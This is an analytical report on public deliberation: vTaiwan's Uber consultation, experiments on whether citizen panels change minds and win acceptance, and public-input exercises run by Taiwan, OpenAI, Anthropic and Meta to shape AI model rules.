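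The dispute over Uber was getting worse in 2016, though short accounts of the case often stop that year, with Uber apparently regulated by consensus. According to FPRI's *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017), a court ruled in November 2015 that the ministry could not ban Uber outright, but a higher court reversed this in February 2016 and found that Uber's core business was transport. In March, Tsai, who had convened the consultation, said that Uber paid no taxes and took no responsibility for accidents (Liao, *Executive Yuan urges Uber to pay taxes*, 2016). Uber maintained that it had always wanted to pay all applicable tax, and that its local insurer couldn't provide the cover they had designed until the government recognised ridesharing.

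A new government took office in May 2016. Tang described its three tactics against uberX: cancel Uber's permission to invest in Taiwan, pursue the company for tax, and keep fining the drivers. In November the ministry asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. Fortune (2016) reported that Uber responded with an open letter asking President Tsai Ing-wen to hold a public hearing on ridesharing and let Taiwan decide. Uber had taken part in a public meeting on ridesharing fifteen months earlier, so it evidently did not think the consultation had settled the matter.

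In December 2016 parliament raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, about $780,000. By then, according to Fortune, the authorities had fined Uber NT$66 million for 465 violations and its drivers another NT$20 million. FPRI gives a much higher total, over $11 million by March 2016, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Uber suspended its service on 10 February 2017 and returned in April, this time working with car rental companies. A photograph in *Uber Is Back in Taiwan After a Two-Month Suspension* (Toh, 2017) shows Uber drivers surrounding the transport ministry in protest.

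The rental arrangement lasted about two years. In 2019 the ministry wrote Article 103-1, which people called the "Uber clause", to stop Uber from offering taxi services through rental firms. The ministry allowed 60 days for comment. When that period ended, Uber said in *Service Continues* that a fair resolution was still some way off and that it had no plans to become a taxi operator. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times warned that drivers would go underground and stop paying tax.

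Drivers could avoid this by becoming licensed multipurpose taxi drivers, a category the ministry had created in 2016. At an April 2019 meeting with Uber's Amit Jain, Tang described the remaining hurdle for rental-car drivers as one additional exam, according to SayIt's transcript, *Meeting with Amit Jain* (2019). The rule took effect on 6 June, with fines of NT$9,000 to NT$90,000 after a grace period. In September the transport minister said that 10,000 drivers might have the licence within six months, according to Taipei Times. The ministry extended the grace period from October to 1 December, when Uber changed its rental-car model to comply with the rule and expanded its existing work with taxis.

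Tang later called the outcome a success, saying that Uber had become a registered taxi fleet that never undercut the meters, that ordinary taxis could charge more when demand was high, and that drivers in rural areas could form co-operatives under the same law. The result does resemble the 2016 terms. But Tang also says that the parties were bound by what they had said in the live meeting, which is hard to reconcile with Uber accepting the terms only after court rulings, heavy fines, a suspension and a further change in the law. The consultation probably helped to shape the rules, but it did not win Uber's support. It is unknown whether it won the public's support, because the survey covered only people who chose to take part.

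### Where the 80% figure comes from

Supporters often say that vTaiwan has dealt with 26 issues and that 80% of them led to government action. The claim goes back to 2018. A blog post from that August, *vTaiwan shows how democracy can be helped by technology*, quotes a description of the project saying that more than 26 topics had gone through the process, "with 20 of them contributing to decisive government action". The organisers probably wrote the description, because it shares distinctive phrases with *vTaiwan* (Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, 2018), a paper by Tang and other organisers. The 80% figure seems to be rounded up from 20 out of 26, which is 77%.

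The numbers then changed as people repeated them. *vTaiwan*, a Harvard student paper, reports 26 uses, with government action "80% of the time". Beautiful Trouble, a resource for activists, reports "more than two dozen cases" and the same percentage. GovAI's *Audrey Tang and Helene Landemore on Taiwan’s Digital Democracy* reports over 30 issues. By January 2020, Tang's interviewers were citing "26 pieces of legislation", although the original count was of topics discussed. Tang did not correct them but said that a few had since moved from draft to law, which means that those few had not been laws in 2018.

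"Contributing to decisive government action" is also an easy standard to meet. It could cover anything from an act of parliament to a ministerial announcement, and none of these sources lists the 20 topics or identifies who judged them. Government bodies proposed some of the topics themselves, as they did with Uber, so they may well have been ready to act already. The Uber case presumably counts as one of the 20, although the government spent the following year trying to force the company out of its existing business. The figure is reasonable evidence that ministries took vTaiwan seriously in its first years, but not of how often the process changed what they did.

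Other cases may have been simpler. Barry credits vTaiwan with ending a six-year deadlock over online alcohol sales in three to five months, a claim worth testing in the same way as the Uber one.

### The criticisms and the organisers' answers

The most serious criticism is that the government had no obligation to heed the results, as MIT Technology Review pointed out in 2018. Tsai's promise of a binding consultation was political and had no legal force. vTaiwan was therefore at level 1 on the scale that Ovadya and colleagues use for panels, where the authority is free to ignore the advice, although a minister had promised that the government would at least reply.

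Tang answered that political pressure would make the cabinet keep its promise. Opposition parties benefit from open government, so they would attack any cabinet that backed out. Tang said this had already happened between May and October 2016, when vTaiwan had no minister responsible for it and legislators pressed the premier to continue it. The organisers also tried to make replying a legal duty. A clause in the Digital Communications Act, itself a product of vTaiwan, would have required the cabinet to respond to citizen-led forums, but parliament did not pass the act. Tang attributed this to a technicality, since both main parties were by then promising a separate digital ministry that would take over the role. Tang expected a later law to settle the matter. Taiwan got its digital ministry in 2022, but vTaiwan now has no direct government support.

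Critics also object that the participants chose themselves. In the years when vTaiwan attracted the most attention, it and a related talk show heard from an average of about 1,000 people per issue, Barry reports, and a group from g0v took part in most of the surveys. In their introduction to the Uber survey, preserved in *UberX 自用車載客*, the organisers told participants that its purpose was to find different groups and the opinions they shared, not to count heads. This is a fair answer if officials use the results only to look for possible compromises, but it does not justify quoting the percentages as if they described the Taiwanese public, as Uber did at the 2015 meeting when it cited 80 to 90% support for new regulations.

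Claims about vTaiwan's size also need care. New Public's *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy* gives it about 200,000 users, or 1% of the population, and *vTaiwan*, by The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, puts its size at over 200,000. The number may come from a mailing list, and joining one takes much less effort than voting on dozens of statements about taxis. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*, a case study based on interviews with current members, says the list had 200,000 people by 2020.

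The number of cases stopped growing after 2018. In July 2016 the premier had said that all substantial national issues should go through a process like vTaiwan's. By August 2018 vTaiwan had averaged about seven topics a year. In January 2020 Tang said the total of 26 had hardly changed. Stakeholders had reached an agreement on electric scooters, but no regulation had followed.

Tang did not regard this as failure. Since 2017 every ministry has had participation officers, civil servants whose job is to involve the public, and by 2020 they had handled 60 cases using methods taken largely from vTaiwan. The government's own petition and consultation site, Join, had attracted more than 10 million visitors in a country of 23 million. Tang described vTaiwan as the research arm, which tries things out, and Join as the place where the government uses the ones that work. That is plausible, and a count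 of cases would not capture this kind of influence. But bringing these methods into government also moved the work from volunteers who set their own rules to officials who answer to ministers. When the digital ministry held its assembly on AI and information integrity in 2024, it used an online platform from Stanford University instead of Polis.

vTaiwan itself is now a small volunteer group. Some descriptions are out of date on this: The Computational Democracy Project still presents it as a government-run process in which officials have to take part. According to People Powered, five to seven active members organise events that draw about 50 people on average, mostly aged 20 to 40 and well educated. They use Polis to map opinions beforehand, and then discuss the most divisive statements in meetings that people can join in person or online.

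The volunteers also use chatbots to summarise opinions, with mixed results. At an event in December 2024 on Taiwan's new law against fraud, they had an AI model remove offensive or emotional language from participants' comments. One comment contained a word that can mean an ordinary driver or, in fraud cases, the person who withdraws the stolen money. The model replaced it with "Basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused the other participants. Volunteers now check the output, and participants vote on whether the summaries reflect their views.

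Parliament had passed the fraud law five months before that event, so the discussion could only influence later changes. The group took a proposal to Join, where it gained enough support for a follow-up meeting in October 2025. The group also presented its work on AI to Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission in March 2025, and says that some of its participants' views appeared in the commission's recommendations on a draft AI law. The members have no figures on how many policies they have shaped, and instead look for signs such as an invitation from an agency or a mention by a politician.

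## Experiments on whether panels change minds and win public acceptance

Political scientists have run two kinds of experiment on citizen panels. One measures whether taking part changes members' opinions. The other tests whether hearing about a panel makes non-members more willing to accept a decision. Germann, Marien and Muradova note in *Scaling Up?* (2022) that almost all existing research covers the members, who are a tiny share of the people a rule affects. The before-and-after figures from Taiwan's 2024 assembly also cover members.

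### How much members change their minds

America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll held in Dallas in September 2019, is one of the best documented cases. Over a long weekend, 526 registered voters discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13 and questioned experts (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). The voters rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions over about the same period but had no briefing or organised discussions.

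The researchers concentrated on the 26 proposals that most divided the two main parties. To qualify, a proposal needed at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale, and most of each party on its own side. After the weekend, Republicans and Democrats were closer together on 22 of the 26. The control group hardly moved. Some of the largest changes were these:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
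|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return legally | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Let fewer refugees settle in the US | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn child | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

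The gap between the parties widened slightly on the Green New Deal, a plan for heavy public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy. Participants as a whole became more liberal on immigration and more conservative on the economy, which makes it less likely that the organisers had slanted all the briefings in one direction.

Democrats' and Republicans' feelings about each other changed along with their opinions. On a "feeling thermometer", Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' ratings of Democrats by 14, both from about 20. The people with the most extreme opinions tended to warm the most.

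Those people also moderated their views on all 26 proposals. The limits of the scale explain some of this, because somebody who starts at 10 can only stay there or move down. But participants moved significantly more than people in the control group who also started at the ends of the scale and faced the same limits.

According to Fishkin and his co-authors, people who only received information changed little or not at all in earlier Deliberative Polls that tested the parts of the process separately. An authority therefore can't expect publishing a panel's briefing to affect the public the way the full process affects the panel's members.

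### Volunteers in Dallas

The main objection to these results is that the people who attended may have differed from the control group from the start. The researchers split a representative sample of voters at random, which would normally make the two groups comparable. But Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022) reports that 2,741 people in the group eligible to attend completed the first questionnaire, and the organisers then drew the participants from those willing to come. Fewer than one in five of the 2,741 ended up in Dallas. The control group only had to fill in a second questionnaire, and 77% of them did.

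The experiment therefore compares people willing to spend a long weekend talking about politics with people willing to fill in a form. A follow-up paper, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024), shows that the two groups differed from the start. The share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points higher in the control group, which also had more white people, more homeowners and somewhat more conservative policy views. But the two groups gave very similar answers about whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons, so the participants don't seem to have been unusually respectful of their opponents.

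This objection doesn't explain away the changes of opinion, because each participant's later answers are compared with their own earlier ones. It is hard to see how volunteering alone could cut Democratic support for the savings bond by 41 points in a weekend. But people who volunteer for a discussion may be more open to persuasion than those who stay at home. If so, the results overstate how far the whole electorate would move, and Deliberative Polls are supposed to show what the whole electorate would think. A better design would draw lots among everyone willing to travel to decide who went. That would give a clean estimate of the effect on volunteers, though not on anyone else.

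*Citizen panels and opinion polls* (Boulianne, Loptson and Kahane, 2018) reports signs of the same problem in a six-day panel on energy and climate. Before the discussions, the panel's members were more optimistic about many of the policy options than poll respondents were. They became more critical as they deliberated, and in three of the five policy areas they ended up closer to the polls, whereas critics of panels often fear that discussion will make members less like the public.

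### Whether the changes last

Ten months after the Dallas weekend, the researchers asked both groups about the 26 proposals again. Their policy score rated the answers from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Participants' average score | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
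| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

About 70% of the shift on immigration had disappeared, as had more than 80% of the shifts on foreign policy and the economy. Health was an exception, but opinion on it had not moved far. Fishkin and colleagues conclude that, compared with the control group, the long-term effects on policy opinions seem to disappear. The warmer feelings towards the other party faded similarly.

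They reply that this doesn't matter much for a panel that advises a government. Its purpose is to find out what people think when they have just heard the arguments, and nobody should expect them to remember it all through a bitter election campaign. This is reasonable if the government acts quickly. But a law can easily take longer than ten months to pass, and by then many of the panel's members may have gone back to opposing what they recommended, which would make them poorly suited to winning public support for the rule.

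Changes in opinion may last longer when participants meet for longer. The energy and climate panel met for roughly twice as long as the voters in Dallas. Its members' opinions changed in two of the five policy areas, and both changes were still there six months later.

The Dallas researchers also report an effect on voting intentions. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a lead of 28 points. In the control group, Biden led by 4 points. Fishkin and his colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening" in which participants followed the campaign more closely, learned more about politics and became more confident in their own opinions.

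The 28-point lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because the participants were more liberal before they arrived. The researchers checked that the differences between the groups had stayed stable over time, which rules out dropout as their cause but doesn't remove them. When the researchers predicted each participant's vote from earlier views and background, participants slightly to the left of centre were still more likely to choose Biden than predicted. The paper estimates that deliberation, by changing policy opinions, shifted the chance of voting for Biden by only about 2 percentage points. Deliberation may well have changed some votes, but probably far fewer than a comparison of the two leads suggests.

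### Telling the public about a panel

A panel may persuade outsiders that a rule is good, or it may lead them to accept a rule they still dislike. Political scientists explain the second possibility with procedural fairness theory, which holds that people feel some obligation to go along with a decision they think was made fairly.

Boulianne (2017), in *Mini‐publics and public opinion*, studied whether citizen panels affect people outside them, using two surveys of the general public, in 2013 and 2014, with 400 people in each. Some respondents heard about the panels and others did not. Hearing about them changed support for some policies but not others. In both surveys, it also raised political efficacy, people's sense that they can understand and influence politics.

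Samples of this size can easily miss a modest effect. If half of each sample heard about a panel, the two halves would have to differ by about 10 percentage points before the researcher could be confident that the difference was not due to chance. The mixed results on policies may therefore mean that panels persuade people only on certain subjects, or that the surveys were too small to detect an effect. Mar and Gastil (2021) describe the wider findings on how panels affect the general public as inconsistent.

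Germann and his co-authors ran a harder and larger test, surveying 1,309 Irish adults online in December 2020 and January 2021. Respondents read about a plan to pay every adult €200 a week, replacing most other benefits and funded by higher taxes, and said whether they supported it. The researchers then asked them to imagine that the country had made a decision that went against their wishes. Supporters read that Ireland had rejected the plan, and opponents read that Ireland had adopted it.

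The researchers varied the rest of the story at random. A third of respondents read that no citizens' assembly had taken part. Another third read that an assembly had opposed their view and that the final decision followed its advice. The last third read that an assembly had shared their view but that the final decision overruled it. In half of the stories parliament made the decision, and in the other half voters made it in a referendum. Respondents then rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the result, both from 0 to 10. The published results imply these averages:

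| Who decided | Role of the assembly | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | None | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament | Parliament followed it | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Parliament | Parliament overruled it | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Referendum | None | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum | Voters followed it | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Referendum | Voters overruled it | 6.9 | 7.0 |

When parliament followed an assembly, people on the losing side rated the process 1.2 points fairer and their willingness to accept the result 0.8 points higher. When parliament overruled an assembly, both gains were too small to distinguish from chance. A referendum without an assembly did better on both measures than an assembly that parliament followed. People apparently value voting themselves more than knowing that a hundred others discussed the issue thoroughly.

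These effects are real but modest. Averaged over parliament and the referendum, an assembly whose recommendation was followed raised acceptance by about 0.6 points, or 22% of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers are spread). A randomly chosen person who had read about such an assembly would be more accepting than a randomly chosen one who had read about no assembly about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the acceptance was there without an assembly. Even people on the losing side of a decision in parliament, with no citizen involvement, gave an average of 5.5.

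The gain came mainly from people with little trust in politicians. This is encouraging for supporters of panels, since governments find it harder to get these people to accept decisions. The gain did not depend on how strong people's opinions were or how important they thought the issue was.

Other experiments had similar results. Germann and colleagues describe work by Werner and Marien in the Netherlands, where people thought decisions were fairer if a panel had been involved, whether or not they liked the outcome. In the scenarios used in that work, parliament always followed the panel. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* reports an experiment with 1,308 people, which also found that a panel can make a process look substantially more legitimate. But the paper criticises earlier studies for describing somewhat idealised panels, when real ones are small and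 many of the people invited do not respond.

### Why a panel might win acceptance

One explanation is that people trust a panel because its members are like them. Sipma and Jacobs cite earlier research in which the public saw panels as especially legitimate if it regarded the participants as "people like them". A 2019 survey in Northern Ireland supports this. Researchers told about 1,000 people about a real one-day panel of 49 citizens on whether the region should stay in the United Kingdom. On a scale of 0 to 10, respondents rated the panel's members 6.1 on average for similarity to themselves, and local politicians 2.5. For each extra point of similarity, they were 0.57 points more willing to accept the panel's conclusion, which favoured staying in the UK. This held after the researchers allowed for respondents' own views on the question.

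Respondents also wanted their political opponents on the panel. On a 10-point scale of importance, unionists, who support staying in the UK, rated including Irish nationalists at 7.8, and nationalists rated including unionists at 7.9. Respondents rated including politicians at only 4.3. Evidently, people can see the members as "like me" even if not everyone on the panel shares their politics.

But the survey can't show that similarity causes acceptance, because nobody randomly varied how similar the panel's members were to respondents. People who already liked the idea of a citizen panel may have been more likely to say its members resembled them. The timing also put politicians at a disadvantage in the comparison, since Northern Ireland had been without a devolved government for more than two years.

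The Irish experiment gives a stronger reason to doubt that similarity is enough. Respondents read the same description of a randomly selected assembly whether or not parliament followed it. If trust in ordinary people explained the whole effect, an overruled assembly should have raised acceptance about as much as one that was followed, but an assembly that parliament overruled hardly raised it at all.

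A simpler explanation is that people accept decisions they like. Liking the outcome is probably the biggest influence on acceptance in ordinary politics, and Germann and colleagues point out that winners tend to regard a decision as fair however it is made. A panel could therefore raise acceptance by persuading people, which would leave fewer losers, as the effect on some policies in Boulianne's surveys suggests. But this can't be the whole explanation, because everyone in the Irish experiment got a result they had said they didn't want, and they were still more accepting of it when it followed an assembly's recommendation.

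The remaining explanation is that people respond to seeing the authority act on the advice. Of the three, it best fits the Irish results for unfavourable outcomes, but the experiment doesn't quite prove it. The decision went against every respondent, so whenever parliament followed the assembly's advice, the assembly had disagreed with the respondent too. People may have accepted the result because parliament had listened to citizens, or because they learned that a group like them had studied the plan and reached the opposite view, which would be closer to persuasion.

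A small change to the story could separate the effect of the assembly's verdict from the effect of parliament's response. The researchers could tell some respondents that parliament had decided before the assembly reported, and that the assembly then happened to reach the same conclusion. If acceptance rose just as much, the verdict would be responsible. Parliament's response would be responsible if acceptance rose only when parliament had waited for the advice and followed it.

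### When the authority ignores the advice

The Irish experiment found no sign that asking citizens and then ignoring them is worse than never asking, a worry shared by critics and supporters of panels. People who read that parliament had overruled an assembly that agreed with them were no more hostile than people who read about no assembly. Overruling the assembly only removed the benefit of having held one.

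The evidence is too thin to conclude that ignoring a panel is safe. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* mentions only two recent studies of how people react when an authority does not follow a panel's recommendations. In an online survey, the Irish respondents read a short story about an imaginary decision on which no minister had made them a promise. That can't reproduce a dispute like the one over President Macron's promise to the French climate convention.

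The imaginary assembly also made a single recommendation, which parliament either followed or didn't. When a government adopts only part of a long list, as in France, people who hear only the government's account may disagree with those who hear only from campaigners about whether it followed the advice, and may react very differently.

If there is a backlash when a government rejects a panel's advice, it will probably be uneven, because people who disliked the advice have no obvious reason to complain. The Irish experiment could not measure this because it included only losers.

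### What this means for AI rules

None of the experiments described here tested whether people would accept an AI rule. They dealt with a basic income, Northern Ireland's constitutional future and other subjects on which many people already have opinions. Kyi and colleagues propose assemblies on personal data, which could also give consent for training AI models. These assemblies depend heavily on outsiders accepting their decisions, but the paper leaves empirical studies to later research.

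Applying these findings to AI involves several guesses. In the Irish experiment, an elected parliament or the voters made the final decision, whereas AI companies or unelected regulators make many of the decisions about AI. A company that follows a panel's recommendations might earn as much credit as a parliament that does so, but critics might also suspect the company of asking only questions whose answers it was willing to accept.

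Publicity is likely to be a bigger problem. In these experiments, every respondent who was assigned a panel read about it a few minutes before answering. Panels in most countries have attracted much less attention than Ireland's assemblies, which dealt with abortion and other prominent issues and received wide media coverage. Germann and colleagues report that even in Ireland, about two thirds of voters had heard of the 2016–2018 Citizens' Assembly, and only about half could identify basic features such as random selection.

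The overall gain in acceptance depends on how many people have heard of the assembly. When parliament followed the assembly, it raised acceptance among losers by 0.8 points on a ten-point scale. By a rough calculation, if two thirds of the losers had heard of the assembly and reacted in the same way, while the others didn't react, the average gain would be about 0.5 points. If only one in twenty had heard of it, as could easily happen with a panel on testing AI models, the gain would be 0.04 points, which is too small for any government to notice.

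An authority that advertises its panel also has to advertise its response, including the recommendations it rejected. It might do better to direct this publicity at people with a direct interest in the rule. For example, a regulator that limits companion chatbots for teenagers could tell parents and teenage users what the panel advised and how the regulator responded.

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask people their views on a specific limit on such chatbots, present them with a decision they oppose, and randomly vary whether a company or a regulator made it and whether it had followed a panel. They would need about 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the average one in Ireland, and about 1,200 in each group for an effect half that size.

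## AI companies ask the public, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, Taiwan's digital ministry and OpenAI each announced plans to ask the public how AI should behave. Both were working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to involve the public in decisions about technology. Anthropic also worked with it that year, while Meta held its own exercise with Stanford University. The Collective Intelligence Project called its events "alignment assemblies", but Taiwan's first one was closer to a stakeholder panel than to a citizens' assembly.

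### Taiwan's Ideathon workshops

In *Alignment Assemblies*, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs says it wanted to reach a public consensus on the needs and risks of AI that it could pass on to policymakers and developers. The cabinet was drafting a basic law on AI at the time. The ministry built its 2023 events around the Ideathon, its call for ideas about a future with AI, and hired National Chengchi University to run them.

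The university began with a Polis survey, in which 403 people cast 8,591 votes on one another's statements. About 95% of voters agreed that AI-generated content should label its sources, and 92% wanted civil servants trained before they used AI at work. Voters were much less sure whether people could trust a government that used AI. Only 48 voted on that statement, and 36% of them agreed, 5% disagreed and the rest passed.

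Workshops in Taipei and Tainan that August and September drew 95 people in total. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, most were volunteers who had contributed to the Ideathon, and the others were experts the organisers had invited. More than 60% worked in digital technology or design, 61% were men, and about 40% were aged 18 to 29. They watched a short play about an office worker who enters an AI-assisted picture in a photo competition, then split into six tables to discuss subjects such as copyright, education and the government's use of AI.

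Participants recommended regular public hearings, compulsory marks on AI-generated work, AI literacy courses, and review committees inside companies. The two workshops disagreed on a smaller point, whether competitions should separate AI entries from human ones. Most groups at one workshop saw no need to, while the other wanted categories based on how much AI the entrant had used.

The organisers acknowledged that the participants came from specific target groups, that many lacked experience of AI's practical limits, and that nobody could guarantee the government would adopt the results. They also wrote that the participants "represent the people" and that their views could serve as a legitimate foundation for national governance. The first description is more accurate because the group was so unusual.

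### OpenAI's grants for democratic methods

In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would design a democratic process for setting AI rules and test it with at least 500 people. OpenAI supplied a list of questions, such as when an assistant should give medical advice or emotional support, though teams could write their own. It said the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding" and that the answers mattered less than better methods of reaching them.

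Nearly 1,000 teams applied for the grants. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports some direct evidence of problems that affect any panel on AI. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behaved. Quotas for age, sex and education would not correct for this. Many teams also found that opinions changed frequently, even from day to day.

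One team, Collective Dialogues, drafted guidelines with American participants on subjects including vaccine information. Every guideline had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. But a few people in each session thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the majority wanted. Their objection wasn't partisan, so agreement between the parties didn't address it.

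OpenAI did not name any rule it had changed because of the grants, but it formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and encoding it in its models. That January, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that the team had two members and wanted to hire two more.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic went further than OpenAI did in 2023 by training a model on what the public had told it. It used its own method, Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles called a constitution. An AI model then compares pairs of possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the developers use these choices to train the chatbot. Replacing the company's list with one from the public should therefore change how the chatbot responds.

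*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project consulted 1,002 American adults on rules for AI. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, which the survey firm's tools could not track. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data.

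Participants voted on statements in Polis and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then turned the statements into training principles in several steps:

- They removed statements that were duplicates, offensive, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275.
- They ranked these by Polis's score for agreement across opinion groups. The software had found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other.
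- They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution.
- They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The lowest score to make the list was 0.723. With two groups, a statement would reach that score if about 85% of each group agreed with it. The smaller opinion group could block a principle it disliked, which partly answers an objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper which points out that the process involves a kind of majority rule. But a minority spread across both groups, or one too small for the software to pick out, could not block a principle.

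The researchers' choices also shaped the public's constitution. They gave it the same number of ideas as Anthropic's. They also removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant, because new principles could not give the model the means to report anything. This made sense for training a chatbot, but it limited the public to advising on how the model answered, not on what Anthropic should do with it.

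About half of the concepts in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than bad. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of these differences by training two models that were identical except for their constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
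|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The ratings use the Elo system from chess. A 22-point lead means raters would prefer the model trained on Anthropic's constitution in about 53% of comparisons, a small gap that was only just statistically significant. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a relatively large improvement on disability. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

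These differences fit what the public had asked for, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. An assembly would probably spend much of its time on those conflicts, because few people object to a chatbot being honest and kind, but they may disagree about which matters more when it can't be both.

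The public model was a research project. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, its 2024 model family, the project added one principle, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution Anthropic used for its products. That is one principle out of 95 ideas, about half of which Anthropic's constitution already covered. This is one of the few cases where an outsider can trace a rule in a commercial AI model back to a public exercise.

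### Meta's Community Forums

Meta first tried what it calls a Community Forum in 2022, on climate misinformation. It then held a much larger one on bullying in virtual reality. Meta says this forum played a direct role in its decision to offer "mute assist", a tool based on automatic speech detection, to people who build virtual worlds on its platform.

For its October 2023 forum on AI chatbots, Meta chose Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, four countries where it has many users. Stanford ran the forum as a Deliberative Poll, in which 1,545 participants considered 38 proposals over a weekend. According to Democracy Technologies, whose reporter observed the event, participants met online for two sessions of about three hours each, held discussions in groups of 8 to 12 and questioned a panel of experts. Together, the two sessions were far shorter than the four full days DemocracyNext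 recommends for an assembly.

Software moderated the discussions, giving each speaker up to 45 seconds and prompting people who had stayed quiet. Many participants didn't realise they could finish early, so groups often sat in silence until the time ran out. Others kept their cameras off and did not contribute while the reporter was watching.

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people, of whom 5,476 expressed interest in taking part in the forum. The control group came from these interested people, which removed one obvious difference between the groups and made the design better in that respect than that of America in One Room, the American Deliberative Poll of 2019. But only 39% of those invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey, so the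 participants were probably still keener than the control group. YouGov had also drawn everyone from its online panels, which people choose to join.

Participants had clear views on what a chatbot should remember and which data it should use. The table shows support after the discussions:

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user doesn't know | 30% | 25% | 38% | 34% |
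| Use past conversations if the user knows | 78% | 74% | 84% | 75% |
| The same, if the user can also see and delete them | 83% | 81% | 88% | 78% |
| Use other data, such as the user's online activity | 65% | 32% | 59% | 43% |
| The same, with the user's permission | 83% | 58% | 80% | 71% |

In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta says the results shaped its products in three areas: notifications that tell users what the AI is doing, chatbot memory, and a more neutral default style. On memory, Meta cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know. Support was high, at 74 to 84%, but in Germany opposition grew from 9% to 14% during the forum weekend. Participants in every country also preferred the version that gave users a right to see and delete the conversations, but Meta omits this preference when it describes the consensus.

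Meta could have learned most of this from an ordinary poll. Before any discussion, between 67% and 78% of participants in each country already supported memory if the user knew about it. The discussions changed opinions more on how often a chatbot should remind people that it isn't human. The share of participants who wanted a reminder in every reply fell from 34% to 19% in the United States and from 22% to 6% in Spain. More people in both countries chose occasional reminders or a single notice at sign-up.

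By the end, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact had also risen by between 4 and 9 percentage points in each country. That result suits a company that sells AI, but it doesn't look like the effect of one-sided briefings, because agreement that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data also rose, by about 11 points in Spain and 12 in the United States.

A year later, Meta held a forum with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. In *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, the Stanford lab announced reforms in response to feedback on the programme. Meta would disclose more about how it used the results, Stanford would hold calls with past participants to tell them what had happened, and independent researchers would get support to study the data.

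Meta's progress on disclosure has been patchy. The March 2026 version of *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants supported personalised AI with user controls, but it doesn't name any product that changed as a result.

### OpenAI tests its rules against public preferences

In 2025 OpenAI consulted the public again, this time on a specific public document, its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. After pilot studies, it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and compared their preferences with the document. All participants had to be able to read English.

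OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains the procedure. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests that OpenAI had selected, and explained their choices. Participants did not read the Model Spec. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Where the two rankings differed most, a researcher or another AI model proposed changes to the document, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept.

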